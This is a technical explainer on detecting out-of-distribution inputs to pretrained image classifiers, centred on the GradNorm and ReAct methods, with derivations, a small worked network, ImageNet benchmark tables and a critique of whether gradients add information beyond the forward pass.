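# Gradient norms and activation clipping for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to pretrained classifiers

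## What does it mean for a trained classifier to detect an unfamiliar input?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its designers choose the list before training, and the network learns from labelled examples to tell the classes apart. In use, it will eventually receive inputs that belong to none of them. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) gives the examples of a disease new to a medical system and an unknown object in front of a self-driving car. An input is in-distribution (ID) if its true class is on the list and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging OOD inputs so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

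Post-hoc methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs by computing a score from an already trained network, without changing its weights. Two such methods, GradNorm and ReAct, appeared in 2021. GradNorm measures the size of a gradient (the slopes that training would use to adjust the weights) at the network's final layer. ReAct caps unusually large values just before that layer. Both build on a few older scores and a shared way of testing them.

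### Why a classifier can be confident about something it has never seen

A standard classifier outputs probabilities that add up to one over the listed classes. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a network trained on cats and dogs still gives an image of an aeroplane a cat probability and a dog probability, and these need not be near 50%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a network learns whatever features separate cats from dogs, so an aeroplane that happens to share one of them can receive a high probability for one class.

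The network adds to the problem by computing its probabilities with an exponential function, so a small increase in one output can shift most of the probability to one class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

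*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks built with ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top output and the next grows in proportion to the factor. The top probability therefore approaches 100%. This holds in almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in a region. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs of unlimited size and pixel values have a maximum. *Preventing Arbitrarily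 High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form removes the effect, but this changes the network itself.

Detection is still possible. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that unfamiliar inputs tend to receive lower top probabilities than familiar ones, even when both are high, and a detector needs only that difference.

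### New classes and changed conditions

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways inputs can depart from the training data. Semantic shift means new classes, while covariate shift means that the same classes look different, for instance in drawings instead of photographs. In an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle class, and familiar objects seen at night are a covariate shift. One would usually like the network to classify the night-time objects correctly, but it has no correct class for the bicycle.

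GradNorm and ReAct aim to detect inputs from classes the classifier was not trained on. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) explicitly exclude covariate shift because the model should generalise in that case. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, with several known classes, this task is close to what other researchers call open-set recognition.

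The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in an experiment than to define, because pictures of new classes usually come from a different collection, with its own framing and image quality. Experiments in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) suggest that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on such differences. They did well on far-OOD data, whose classes are remote from the training classes, but worse on near-OOD data, whose classes are similar, especially when the familiar classes also appeared under changed conditions. A detector may therefore test well partly because the new pictures differ in style.

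### The last stage of the network, and two scores

Most of a network's layers serve to turn a picture into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. Its entries are the penultimate activations. The ResNet-18 network that Sun and colleagues trained on small images has 512 of them, and because they come out of a ReLU none is negative. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of weights per class, and adds a vector of constants b, the bias. The results are the logits, one per class:

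f = Wh + b

The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The simplest detection score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing it with the energy score:

energy score = log Σ_j exp(f_j)

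(Liu and colleagues define energy itself with a minus sign and flip the sign for detection. With the sign as above, higher means more in-distribution.)

The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Adding 5 to every logit raises the energy score by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The top probabilities for a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number were nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

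They also argue that energy has a theoretical advantage because it is aligned with how probable an input is under the training data. This argument looks weaker. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the predicted probabilities, so it stays the same when every logit for an input rises by the same amount. That shift does change the energy score, so the loss alone does not determine the score's level. Whether that level separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs has to be tested by experiment.

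### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a network has four features, three classes and no bias. The weights are (1, 1, 1, 0) for class 1, (0, 0, 0, 1) for class 2 and (0, 0, 0, 0) for class 3. The logit for class 1 is therefore the sum of the first three features, the logit for class 2 is the fourth feature, and the logit for class 3 is always zero. Three inputs produce the following scores.

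| Input | Feature vector h | Logits | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3.09 |
| B | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 3, 0) | 0.91 | 3.09 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.63 | 1.96 |

For A, exp(3) is 20.09 and the two zero logits contribute 1 each, so the sum is 22.09. The logarithm of that sum is 3.09, and 20.09 divided by 22.09 is 0.91. B has the same logits in a different order, so its scores are the same.

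A represents an ID input, with its evidence spread over several features of ordinary size. B represents an OOD input that produces one extreme activation, and C an OOD input that activates the network's features only weakly. Both scores are lower for C than for A, but neither separates A from B, even though their feature vectors have nothing in common. The network also reproduces the effect that Hein and colleagues proved. Multiplying C by ten changes its logits to (15, 5, 0) and raises its top probability above 0.9999.

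### From a score to a detector

A detector computes a score for each input, accepts the input as familiar if the score reaches a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Researchers usually set the threshold at the value that 95% of ID inputs reach, so this step requires no unfamiliar examples. With a threshold of 2.5 on the energy score, the small network would accept A, wrongly accept B and reject C.

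FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Suppose that 10,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs arrive and the FPR95 is 31%. The detector rejects 500 of the ID inputs and accepts 310 of the OOD inputs. It therefore raises 1,190 alarms, of which 690 are correct. If only 100 OOD inputs had arrived among the 10,000 ID inputs, the FPR95 would still be 31%, but there would be 69 correct alarms and 500 false ones. FPR95 doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are, which may matter as much as the score in deployment.

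AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The 10,000 and 1,000 inputs above form ten million pairs, and an AUROC of 93% means that the ID input scores higher in 9.3 million of them. In the small network, A scores higher than C and ties with B, so the AUROC is 75%. The digit classifier that assigned 91% to random noise had an AUROC of 90% on that noise, so its inflated probabilities were still usable for ranking.

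FPR95 and AUROC can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold near the bottom of the ID scores, while AUROC depends on all possible thresholds. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% but raised the average AUROC by only one point. On texture images, the FPR95 improved from 59% to 53%, but the AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

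### The 2021 ImageNet test and the usual rivals

Early work relied on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) showed that such results do not always carry over to larger problems. Huang and Li trained the same type of network on different numbers of classes from ImageNet-1k, a collection of ordinary photographs. As the number of classes rose from 50 to the full 1,000, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17% to 77%.

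Huang and Li then built the test that both GradNorm and ReAct use. The ID inputs come from ImageNet-1k, and the OOD inputs come from four other collections. Huang and Li hand-picked 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, 50 nature-related scenes from SUN and 50 scene categories from Places, all absent from ImageNet-1k, and sampled 10,000 images from each of these three collections. The fourth set is all 5,640 images of surface patterns in Textures. The SUN and Places selections overlap heavily. The category lists printed by Sun and colleagues share more than thirty entries, including badlands, cornfields and icebergs. Papers usually report the average over the four sets, which comes close to counting outdoor scenery twice.

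Besides MSP and energy, new methods usually face two older rivals. ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, nudges the picture slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, and then takes the MSP. The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far h lies from the nearest class average μ_k, allowing for the spread Σ of the features within classes:

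Mahalanobis score = max_k −(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Sun and colleagues ran these four scores on a ResNet-50. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), which introduced GradNorm, reported them for a ResNetv2-101. The averages over the four OOD sets, in per cent, were as follows.

| Score | ResNet-50: FPR95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNetv2-101: FPR95 | ResNetv2-101: AUROC |
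|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.95 | 81.99 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 56.48 | 85.41 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 86.17 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.43 | 55.47 | 81.69 | 62.02 |

Switching networks alone changes the FPR95 of MSP by ten points and that of energy by nearly thirteen. GradNorm's main results come from one of these networks and ReAct's from the other, so they are not directly comparable.

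The Mahalanobis score does poorly on both. Yet when Lee and colleagues tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, it detected 90.9% of unfamiliar scene images, while ODIN detected 45.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of modelling a thousand classes at once.

The features themselves set a harder limit on detection. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. In a second experiment, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from several ImageNet networks. No real detector has such labels, yet the classifier still could not cleanly separate the more difficult OOD sets. A better detector might avoid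 some of that error, since a linear classifier only approximates the best possible one. But if two inputs produce the same features h, no score computed from h can distinguish them. This limit applies to both ReAct and GradNorm at the final layer, because both start from h.

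## How is a gradient at the final layer turned into a novelty score?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the prediction disagrees with the label. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. Steeper slopes lead to larger adjustments. After training, the weights stay fixed, but one can still compute the size of the gradient for a new input. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, proposed treating that size as a sign of how unfamiliar the input is.

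Computing a loss requires a label, which a new input doesn't have, so Lee and AlRegib use a "confounding label" that differs from any label used in training. In their experiments, it marks every class as correct at once. Their example is a classifier trained on dogs and horses that receives the label "car". If the picture shows a dog, the network already has features for it, and an update would only have to connect those features to the new label. If the picture shows something unfamiliar, the update would also have to create new features. They therefore expected novel inputs to produce larger gradients.

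The method uses binary cross-entropy loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For each set of weights or biases in the network, it computes the squared L2 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its squared entries, so each picture produces a list of numbers. In a first test, on a ResNet-18 trained on handwritten digits, the gradients were smaller for digits than for pictures from four other collections, while the loss values for the digits and the other pictures overlapped.

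Lee and AlRegib trained a small two-layer network as a detector to tell ID lists from OOD lists. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it reached an AUROC of 99.84% on house numbers, compared with 88.30% for MSP. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, it reached 93.18%, compared with 99.68% for the Mahalanobis score with all its refinements.

The detector had a large advantage in these figures because its training examples came from the same OOD collections as its test examples. The figures are also little evidence about the reasoning behind the method, because a trained detector can use any pattern in the lists, including one where small gradients in some layer indicate a novel input.

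### Why the opposite expectation is also reasonable

GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues published a year later, needs no trained detector. It uses the size of the gradient as the score, and familiar inputs are expected to have the *larger* gradients. Its made-up label is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. A familiar input usually gets a confident prediction, so moving that prediction towards uniform would take a large change. An unfamiliar input may get a prediction that is already spread out and needs little change.

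Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the two papers draw opposite conclusions about essentially the same loss. (The match is approximate because Lee and AlRegib's formula adds up separate binary losses.) Both conclusions are defensible because they concern different parts of the network. Lee and AlRegib reason about the features that earlier layers would have to learn, while Huang and colleagues reason about the distance between the prediction and the label. Neither paper proves that its effect must be stronger. But an update to the final layer cannot change the features that layer receives, so Lee and AlRegib's argument has little force there.

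Whether OOD inputs have larger or smaller gradients than in-distribution inputs can depend on the network. Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, tested GradNorm on two classifiers trained on the same pictures of house numbers, each against six OOD sets. Its AUROC was 97% to 98% on a ResNet and 38% to 42% on a DenseNet. An AUROC below 50% means that the OOD inputs usually had the larger gradients, as Lee and AlRegib had expected.

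### Deriving the score

GradNorm starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For C classes, the divergence from the uniform distribution to the softmax output p is

D = Σ_k (1/C) log( (1/C) / p_k )

It is zero when every class has probability 1/C, and it grows as the probability of any class approaches zero. Huang and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature T, as in ODIN. Substituting the softmax formula gives

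D = log Σ_j exp(f_j / T) − (1/CT) Σ_k f_k − log C

At T = 1, the first term is the energy score and the second is the average logit. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms equally, so D, like the softmax output, stays the same.

The next step is the slope of D for each logit. The derivative of the first term with respect to f_k is p_k / T, and the second term contributes −1/CT:

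∂D/∂f_k = (1/T) (p_k − 1/C)

The slope is positive for classes with more than an equal share of the probability and negative for the rest.

The weight W_ki connects feature i to class k. Raising it by a small amount raises the logit f_k by h_i times that amount and leaves the other logits alone. By the chain rule,

∂D/∂W_ki = (1/T) (p_k − 1/C) h_i

The whole gradient is therefore an outer product: a table with the same shape as W, in which each entry is the product of one number for the class and one number for the feature. The derivatives are with respect to the final layer's weights, unlike in ODIN, which uses derivatives with respect to the pixels.

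The last step is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Since every entry is a product, the sum splits into two factors:

S = (1/CT) · U · V

U = Σ_i |h_i|

V = Σ_k |1 − C p_k|

U is the L1 norm of the feature vector, and V measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from uniform. An input with a higher score S is treated as more in-distribution. The temperature T is usually set to 1.

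When there are many classes, V falls much less than MSP if a prediction is split among a few of them. V ranges from 0 for a uniform prediction to 2(C − 1) for one that puts all its probability on a single class, so its maximum is 1,998 for ImageNet's thousand classes. If the prediction is split evenly among ten classes, MSP falls from 1 to 0.1, but V only falls to 1,980. V drops to half its maximum only when an even split covers about 500 classes. Splits among a few classes, which are common for familiar pictures of similar animals or objects, therefore barely lower V.

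### The score on the small network

For input A, the probabilities are 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045, and subtracting one third from each gives slopes of 0.576, −0.288 and −0.288. The three active features each have the value 1, so each slope appears three times in the gradient table, and the absolute values add up to 3.46. The formula gives the same result for A and also applies to the other inputs.

| Input | U | V | GradNorm score S |
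|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| B | 3 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| C | 2 | 1.77 | 1.18 |

C scores well below A, as it should, but A and B tie, as they did under MSP and the energy score. A's gradient table has nine nonzero entries in the first three features' columns, while B's has three entries, each three times as large, in the fourth feature's column. The absolute values add up to the same total in both tables, so the score doesn't reflect this difference.

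GradNorm also does not protect against the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues described. Multiplying C by ten raises U to 20 and V almost to its maximum of 4, so the score rises to 26.7, nearly eight times A's score.

### Why a one-hot target reverses the sign

In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, which predates both of these methods, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) computed gradients as if the network's own prediction were the correct label, using a one-hot target with probability 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. They interpreted a large gradient as "re-learning-stress", a sign that the network would need major changes if its prediction were true. On a small network trained on handwritten digits, the gradient's L1 norm separated correctly classified digits from letters with an AUROC of 87.2%, compared with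 87.6% for MSP.

With a one-hot target, the slope is p_k − 1 for the predicted class and p_k for every other class. The absolute values add up to twice the probability that the predicted class lacks, so at T = 1 the L1 norm of the final-layer gradient is

S_one-hot = 2 (1 − MSP) · U

A and B now score 0.54 and C scores 1.49, so the order reverses. Training lowers this kind of loss on familiar inputs, so their gradients are small. With a uniform target, their gradients are large because training has made the classifier confident on them.

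Huang and colleagues tried the one-hot target on ImageNet, flipping the sign so that a higher score still meant a more familiar input. On the SUN scenes, its FPR95 was 94.83%, compared with 46.48% for GradNorm. A random score would get 95%. They take this as evidence for using information from all the classes.

The formula suggests that most of the gap comes from how U combines with the other factor. Ranking inputs by 1 − MSP, with the sign flipped, is the same as ranking them by MSP, which had an FPR95 of 79.98% on SUN with this network. Multiplying by U must account for the further rise to 94.83%. U tends to be larger for ID inputs while 1 − MSP tends to be smaller, so the two factors offset each other. With a uniform target, both factors tend to be larger for ID inputs. V alone has an FPR95 of 69.49% on SUN, about ten points better than MSP, and this part of the gain comes from looking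 at all the classes. The other 38 points depend on whether U reinforces or offsets the other factor.

### Two detectors with similar names

The open-source library pytorch-ood includes both versions. Its GradNorm detector (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*) is a simplified form of Lee and AlRegib's method. It adds up the squared gradient norms over the whole network, without a trained detector, and treats a higher total as more OOD. According to the documentation, this tends to give an AUROC near 50% when the ID and OOD data are similarly complex. Huang and colleagues' method is called GradNormKL, and its code (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*) negates the norm so that a smaller gradient counts as more OOD.

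The GradNorm detector applies a softmax before comparing the output with the all-ones label, so its loss is exactly C times the cross-entropy with a uniform target over the C classes. If a user restricts the detector to the final layer's weights, it ranks inputs in the reverse order of the L2 version of Huang and colleagues' score. The L2 version had an average AUROC of 79% on their ImageNet network, so the reversed ranking would have 21%.

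GradNormKL also differs from the published method in its loss and its default choice of layers. Its binary cross-entropy loss has an extra term for the probability that each class is wrong, so the slopes are not exactly p_k − 1/C. By default, it uses the gradient of every layer, although the usage example in pytorch-ood's *GradNormKL* limits it to the last. Another library, detectors, uses only the last layer's weights. It also drops the factor 1/C, but this does not change the ranking.

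### Results in 2021

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 from Google's BiT family of image classifiers, trained on ImageNet-1k. Energy was the best of the four older scores on average, and the table compares it with GradNorm on each OOD set, in per cent.

| OOD set | Energy: FPR95 | GradNorm: FPR95 | Energy: AUROC | GradNorm: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 64.91 | 50.03 | 88.48 | 90.33 |
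| SUN | 65.33 | 46.48 | 85.32 | 89.03 |
| Places | 73.02 | 60.86 | 81.37 | 84.82 |
| Textures | 80.87 | 61.42 | 75.79 | 81.07 |
| Average | 71.03 | 54.70 | 82.74 | 86.31 |

The improvement over energy is large and appears on all four sets. On Textures, the Mahalanobis score had an even lower FPR95, at 52.23%, but its AUROC was only 72.10%. The gradient-based detector was still weak, accepting more than half of the unfamiliar pictures on average.

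On a DenseNet-121, the average FPR95 fell from 51.29% with energy to 41.00% with GradNorm. The average AUROC rose only from 87.30% to 88.07%, and on Places it fell from 84.29% to 83.04%. On this network, then, GradNorm improves detection mostly around the 95% threshold and hardly improves the overall ranking of inputs.

Huang and colleagues also trained a small ResNet-20 on each of the CIFAR collections. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 28.39%, compared with 37.16% for Mahalanobis, the best older score. With CIFAR-100, GradNorm averaged 56.10% and energy 70.57%. Results varied widely across OOD datasets. GradNorm accepted almost none of the cropped scenes from LSUN (0.23% and 1.12%), but it did worse than energy on the scenes of Places365 with both ID sets. The later benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) did not reproduce the strong CIFAR-10 result. GradNorm's AUROC there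 was below 58% on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

To compare GradNorm with Lee and AlRegib's method, Huang and colleagues retrained that method's detector on ImageNet, using random noise instead of real OOD images. Without examples from the test datasets, the detector had an average FPR95 of 70.15%, about the same as the energy score's. It still beat GradNorm on Textures, 43.39% to 61.42%.

### Which design choices matter

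Huang and colleagues changed one part of GradNorm at a time on the ResNetv2-101. The figures are percentages averaged over the four OOD sets.

| Variant | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm (last layer, L1 norm, T = 1) | 54.70 | 86.31 |
| Gradient of all layers | 69.35 | 81.14 |
| Gradient of the fourth block of layers only | 65.07 | 85.11 |
| Gradient of the first block only | 73.52 | 76.41 |
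| L2 norm | 76.83 | 79.00 |
| Largest single entry (L∞ norm) | 83.56 | 74.27 |
| T = 0.0625 | 70.95 | 74.74 |
| T = 2 | 55.19 | 86.13 |
| T = 1024 | 70.87 | 76.75 |
| U alone | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| V alone | 73.18 | 81.66 |

These comparisons use the same OOD sets as the main results, so the margin of the winning settings is probably somewhat flattering.

The last layer gives the best result. It also requires the least computation, because the calculation doesn't have to go back through the rest of the network. Igoe and colleagues argue that detection needs no gradient at all. Even in the first block, the AUROC is well above 50%, so familiar inputs tended to have larger gradients there too. The need to learn new features would be expected to dominate the gradient in the early layers, if anywhere, but it did not on this network.

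The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it gives large entries more weight. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why it does worse. The results from the small network are consistent with their explanation. Under the L2 norm, A scores 1.22 and B scores 2.12, so the OOD input with one extreme activation (B) now ranks above the familiar input with several ordinary ones (A).

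Norms with an exponent below 1 instead give more weight to many small entries. An exponent of 0.8 gave an average FPR95 of 55.80%, close to that of the L1 norm, but results on individual OOD sets differed greatly. Compared with the L1 norm, FPR95 fell from 61.42% to 33.40% on Textures and rose from 50.03% to 66.25% on iNaturalist. The L1 norm is a compromise between OOD sets where different exponents work better.

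A very low temperature makes every prediction nearly certain. V is then almost the same for all inputs, so only U still affects the ranking. Consistent with this, FPR95 is 70.95% at T = 0.0625 and 71.00% for U alone.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperatures to V shrinking towards zero. That cannot be the full explanation, because shrinking every score by the same factor leaves FPR95 and AUROC unchanged. At a high temperature, C p_k − 1 is approximately the difference between the logit f_k and the average logit, divided by T. V then measures how widely the logits spread around their average, which makes it a less useful score on these data. The best temperature also depends on the OOD set. FPR95 was about five points lower with T = 2 than with T = 1 on SUN and Places, but T = 2 did worse on the other two sets.

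Neither U nor V alone does much better than energy, but their product has an FPR95 more than 16 points lower than either one and beats both on all four datasets. U does better than V on SUN and Textures, while V does better on iNaturalist and, narrowly, on Places. These results are consistent with U and V making different mistakes, since an OOD input with a confident prediction may still have weak features. Using the KL divergence directly as a score also did worse than GradNorm, which is unsurprising because it has no factor corresponding to U.

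Huang and colleagues compared five BiT networks of different depths and widths. The table lists each width as a multiple of the standard width.

| Width | Layers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 56.91 | 84.17 |
| 1 | 101 | 55.84 | 84.63 |
| 2 | 152 | 61.76 | 81.33 |
| 3 | 50 | 61.74 | 81.89 |
| 3 | 101 | 66.20 | 78.89 |

The three wider networks all did worse. Tripling the width raised FPR95 by about five points at 50 layers and ten at 101 layers. Depth had a less regular effect, since going from 50 to 101 layers helped slightly at standard width but hurt at triple width. The small gain at standard width may mean nothing, because the 101-layer network has an FPR95 of 55.84% here and 54.70% in the main results. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, which is as large as the gain.

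Huang and colleagues conclude that too many parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD inputs harder to tell apart, and that GradNorm suits networks of moderate size. The comparison includes no figures for MSP or energy on the larger networks, so it doesn't show whether GradNorm is the only score that gets worse on them.

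## Does the gradient norm contain anything the forward pass does not?

The GradNorm score depends only on the feature vector h and the predicted probabilities. The network computes both in its forward pass, the run from input to prediction. Igoe and colleagues therefore argue that GradNorm works because it combines a measure of the features with a measure of the prediction, and that backpropagation, the backward pass that produces gradients, contributes nothing.

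### The score without a gradient

The factor V is a standard quantity up to a constant. The total variation (TV) distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Between the prediction and the uniform distribution, it is

TV = ½ Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|

V is 2C times this distance, so the score becomes

S = 2 · U · TV / T

The TV distance also equals the total amount by which the favoured classes exceed an equal share of the probability. For input A of the small network, only class 1 exceeds its share of one third, by 0.576. The feature norm U is 3, so the score is 2 × 3 × 0.576 = 3.46, which matches the sum of the nine entries in the gradient table.

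This saves little time, because computing the gradient for the final layer alone is already fast. But it makes it easier to score many images at once, because a standard backward pass returns only the sum of their gradients, not the norm of each one.

The formula is more useful for understanding what GradNorm measures. The TV distance is at least the MSP minus 1/C, because the top class alone contributes that much. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the distance is therefore between 0.899 and 0.999 whenever the top probability is 90% or more. Among such inputs, differences in the prediction can change the score by about 11% at most, so any larger difference in feature norm determines which input scores higher. At T = 1, their scores are close to twice their feature norms. When the network gives an out-of-distribution image a very high top probability, GradNorm can detect the image only if its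 feature norm is small.

The same reasoning covers other scores built on the final layer's gradient. Every entry of that gradient is a slope times a feature, so any Lp norm of it is the norm of the slopes times the norm of the features. The gradient's direction also follows from h and p. A score based on direction could still be useful, because it would be a different function of the same numbers.

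In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient is still an outer product, but one of its two factors comes from the backward pass and depends on the weights of all the layers above. In a convolutional layer, each weight acts at many positions in the image, so the gradient is a sum of outer products and its norm no longer factors into a product of two norms. The identity therefore settles the question only for the last-layer norm that GradNorm uses, and whether gradients from other layers help remains open.

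### Another gradient score, with the opposite sign

If GradNorm's success came from its particular loss, other gradient scores should do worse. Igoe and colleagues constructed another score, ExGrad, to test this. GradNorm takes the norm of the equally weighted average of the gradients for all possible labels. ExGrad takes the norm of each label's gradient first, then averages the norms, weighting each by the label's predicted probability.

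At the final layer and T = 1, the norm for label k is 2(1 − p_k) · U, by the same calculation as for the one-hot target. Averaging over the labels gives

S_ExGrad = 2 · U · Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)

The sum is small for confident predictions, so a lower ExGrad score means a more familiar input. On the small network, A and B each score 1.01 and C scores 2.13.

As with the one-hot target, the output factor and the feature norm partly cancel. C's output factor is about three times A's, but C's score is only about twice A's because its feature norm is smaller.

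### What the feature norm adds to the prediction

Igoe and colleagues first used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or CIFAR-10. They tested each network with the other two datasets as OOD data, for six pairings in total. They then repeated the main comparisons on the ImageNet test and the ResNetv2-101 model that Huang and colleagues had used.

The table gives the average AUROC, as a percentage, for four output terms, both alone and multiplied by the feature norm U. VarSum is one minus ExGrad's output factor, so higher values indicate more familiar inputs. TV times U ranks inputs exactly as GradNorm does.

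| Output term | Six small pairings: alone | Six small pairings: times U | ImageNet: alone | ImageNet: times U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 91.0 | 89.6 | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| TV | 93.5 | 90.6 | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| VarSum | 93.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |

On the small pairings, ExGrad reached 92.5%, ahead of GradNorm but behind three of the four output terms used alone. TV beat plain MSP by only 0.3 points, which means little with six pairings that share three networks. Comparing TV with GradNorm is more informative because they differ only by the factor U. TV alone did better on five of the six pairings, so the feature norm usually made detection worse on these networks.

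The exception was the CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD data, where multiplying by U raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. On the SVHN network with handwritten digits as OOD data, multiplying by U lowered the AUROC from 81.1% to 73.5%, while ExGrad, which scores inputs with large feature norms as more unfamiliar, reached 84.0%. Both SVHN results make sense if the handwritten digits tended to have larger feature norms than the house numbers the network was trained on.

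On ImageNet, multiplying by the feature norm improved detection for every output term except VarSum. Igoe and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more overconfident, so their predictions alone are a weaker sign of whether an input is familiar. The feature norm times energy beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by 0.6 to 2.3 AUROC points. GradNorm can be computed without a gradient, so this result mainly shows that its output term, which comes from the KL divergence, is not the best one to pair with the feature norm. The comparison covers one large network and reports only AUROC, so it doesn't establish how far using energy would reduce the number of OOD inputs accepted at the 95% threshold.

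ExGrad fell to 69.4% on ImageNet, about ten points below the result for its output factor alone. Igoe and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suspect the larger number of classes. Cancellation between ExGrad's two factors is a simpler explanation, and it is consistent with the failure of the one-hot target on the same network.

That explanation does not apply to VarSum times U, because the two factors should reinforce each other. On each of the four OOD sets, the product's AUROC is within half a point of what Huang and colleagues found for U alone, as if VarSum had hardly varied between inputs. But VarSum's formula allows values from 0.001 to 1. The calculation may have differed from the printed formula, so the product's low AUROC is weak evidence against this output term.

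A similar doubt affects one of the seven gradient scores in the small-scale comparison. It averages the gradients over labels weighted by their predicted probabilities and then takes the squared L2 norm. That average is zero for every input:

Σ_k p_k ∇ log p_k = Σ_k ∇p_k = ∇1 = 0

A score that is always zero has an AUROC of 50%, but Igoe and colleagues report 74.1% for the last layer. Either rounding errors happened to differ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, or the code computed something else. Neither problem affects the identity for GradNorm, which follows from algebra.

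### Choosing a different norm for the features

Huang and colleagues varied the norm of the whole gradient, which changes how both the features and the slopes are treated. Writing the score as a product makes it possible to change the feature norm alone. Igoe and colleagues tried twelve exponents for that norm with each of the four output terms. The best of the 48 combinations, energy times the L0.3 norm, had an average AUROC of 91.7% on ImageNet.

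The L0.3 norm raises each activation to the power 0.3, adds the results and raises the sum to the power 1/0.3. It is larger when an input activates many features, and one very large activation adds little to it. On the small network, the L1 norm times energy is 9.3 for both A and B, while the L0.3 norm times energy is about 121 for A, 9 for B and 100 for C. This is the first score to rank the familiar input, A, above both unfamiliar ones.

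Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exponent on the benchmark's own test sets, so 91.7% is probably too optimistic for new data. A fair test would fix the exponent first, then try it on other OOD sets and networks.

### Does a large gradient mean that the network lacks features?

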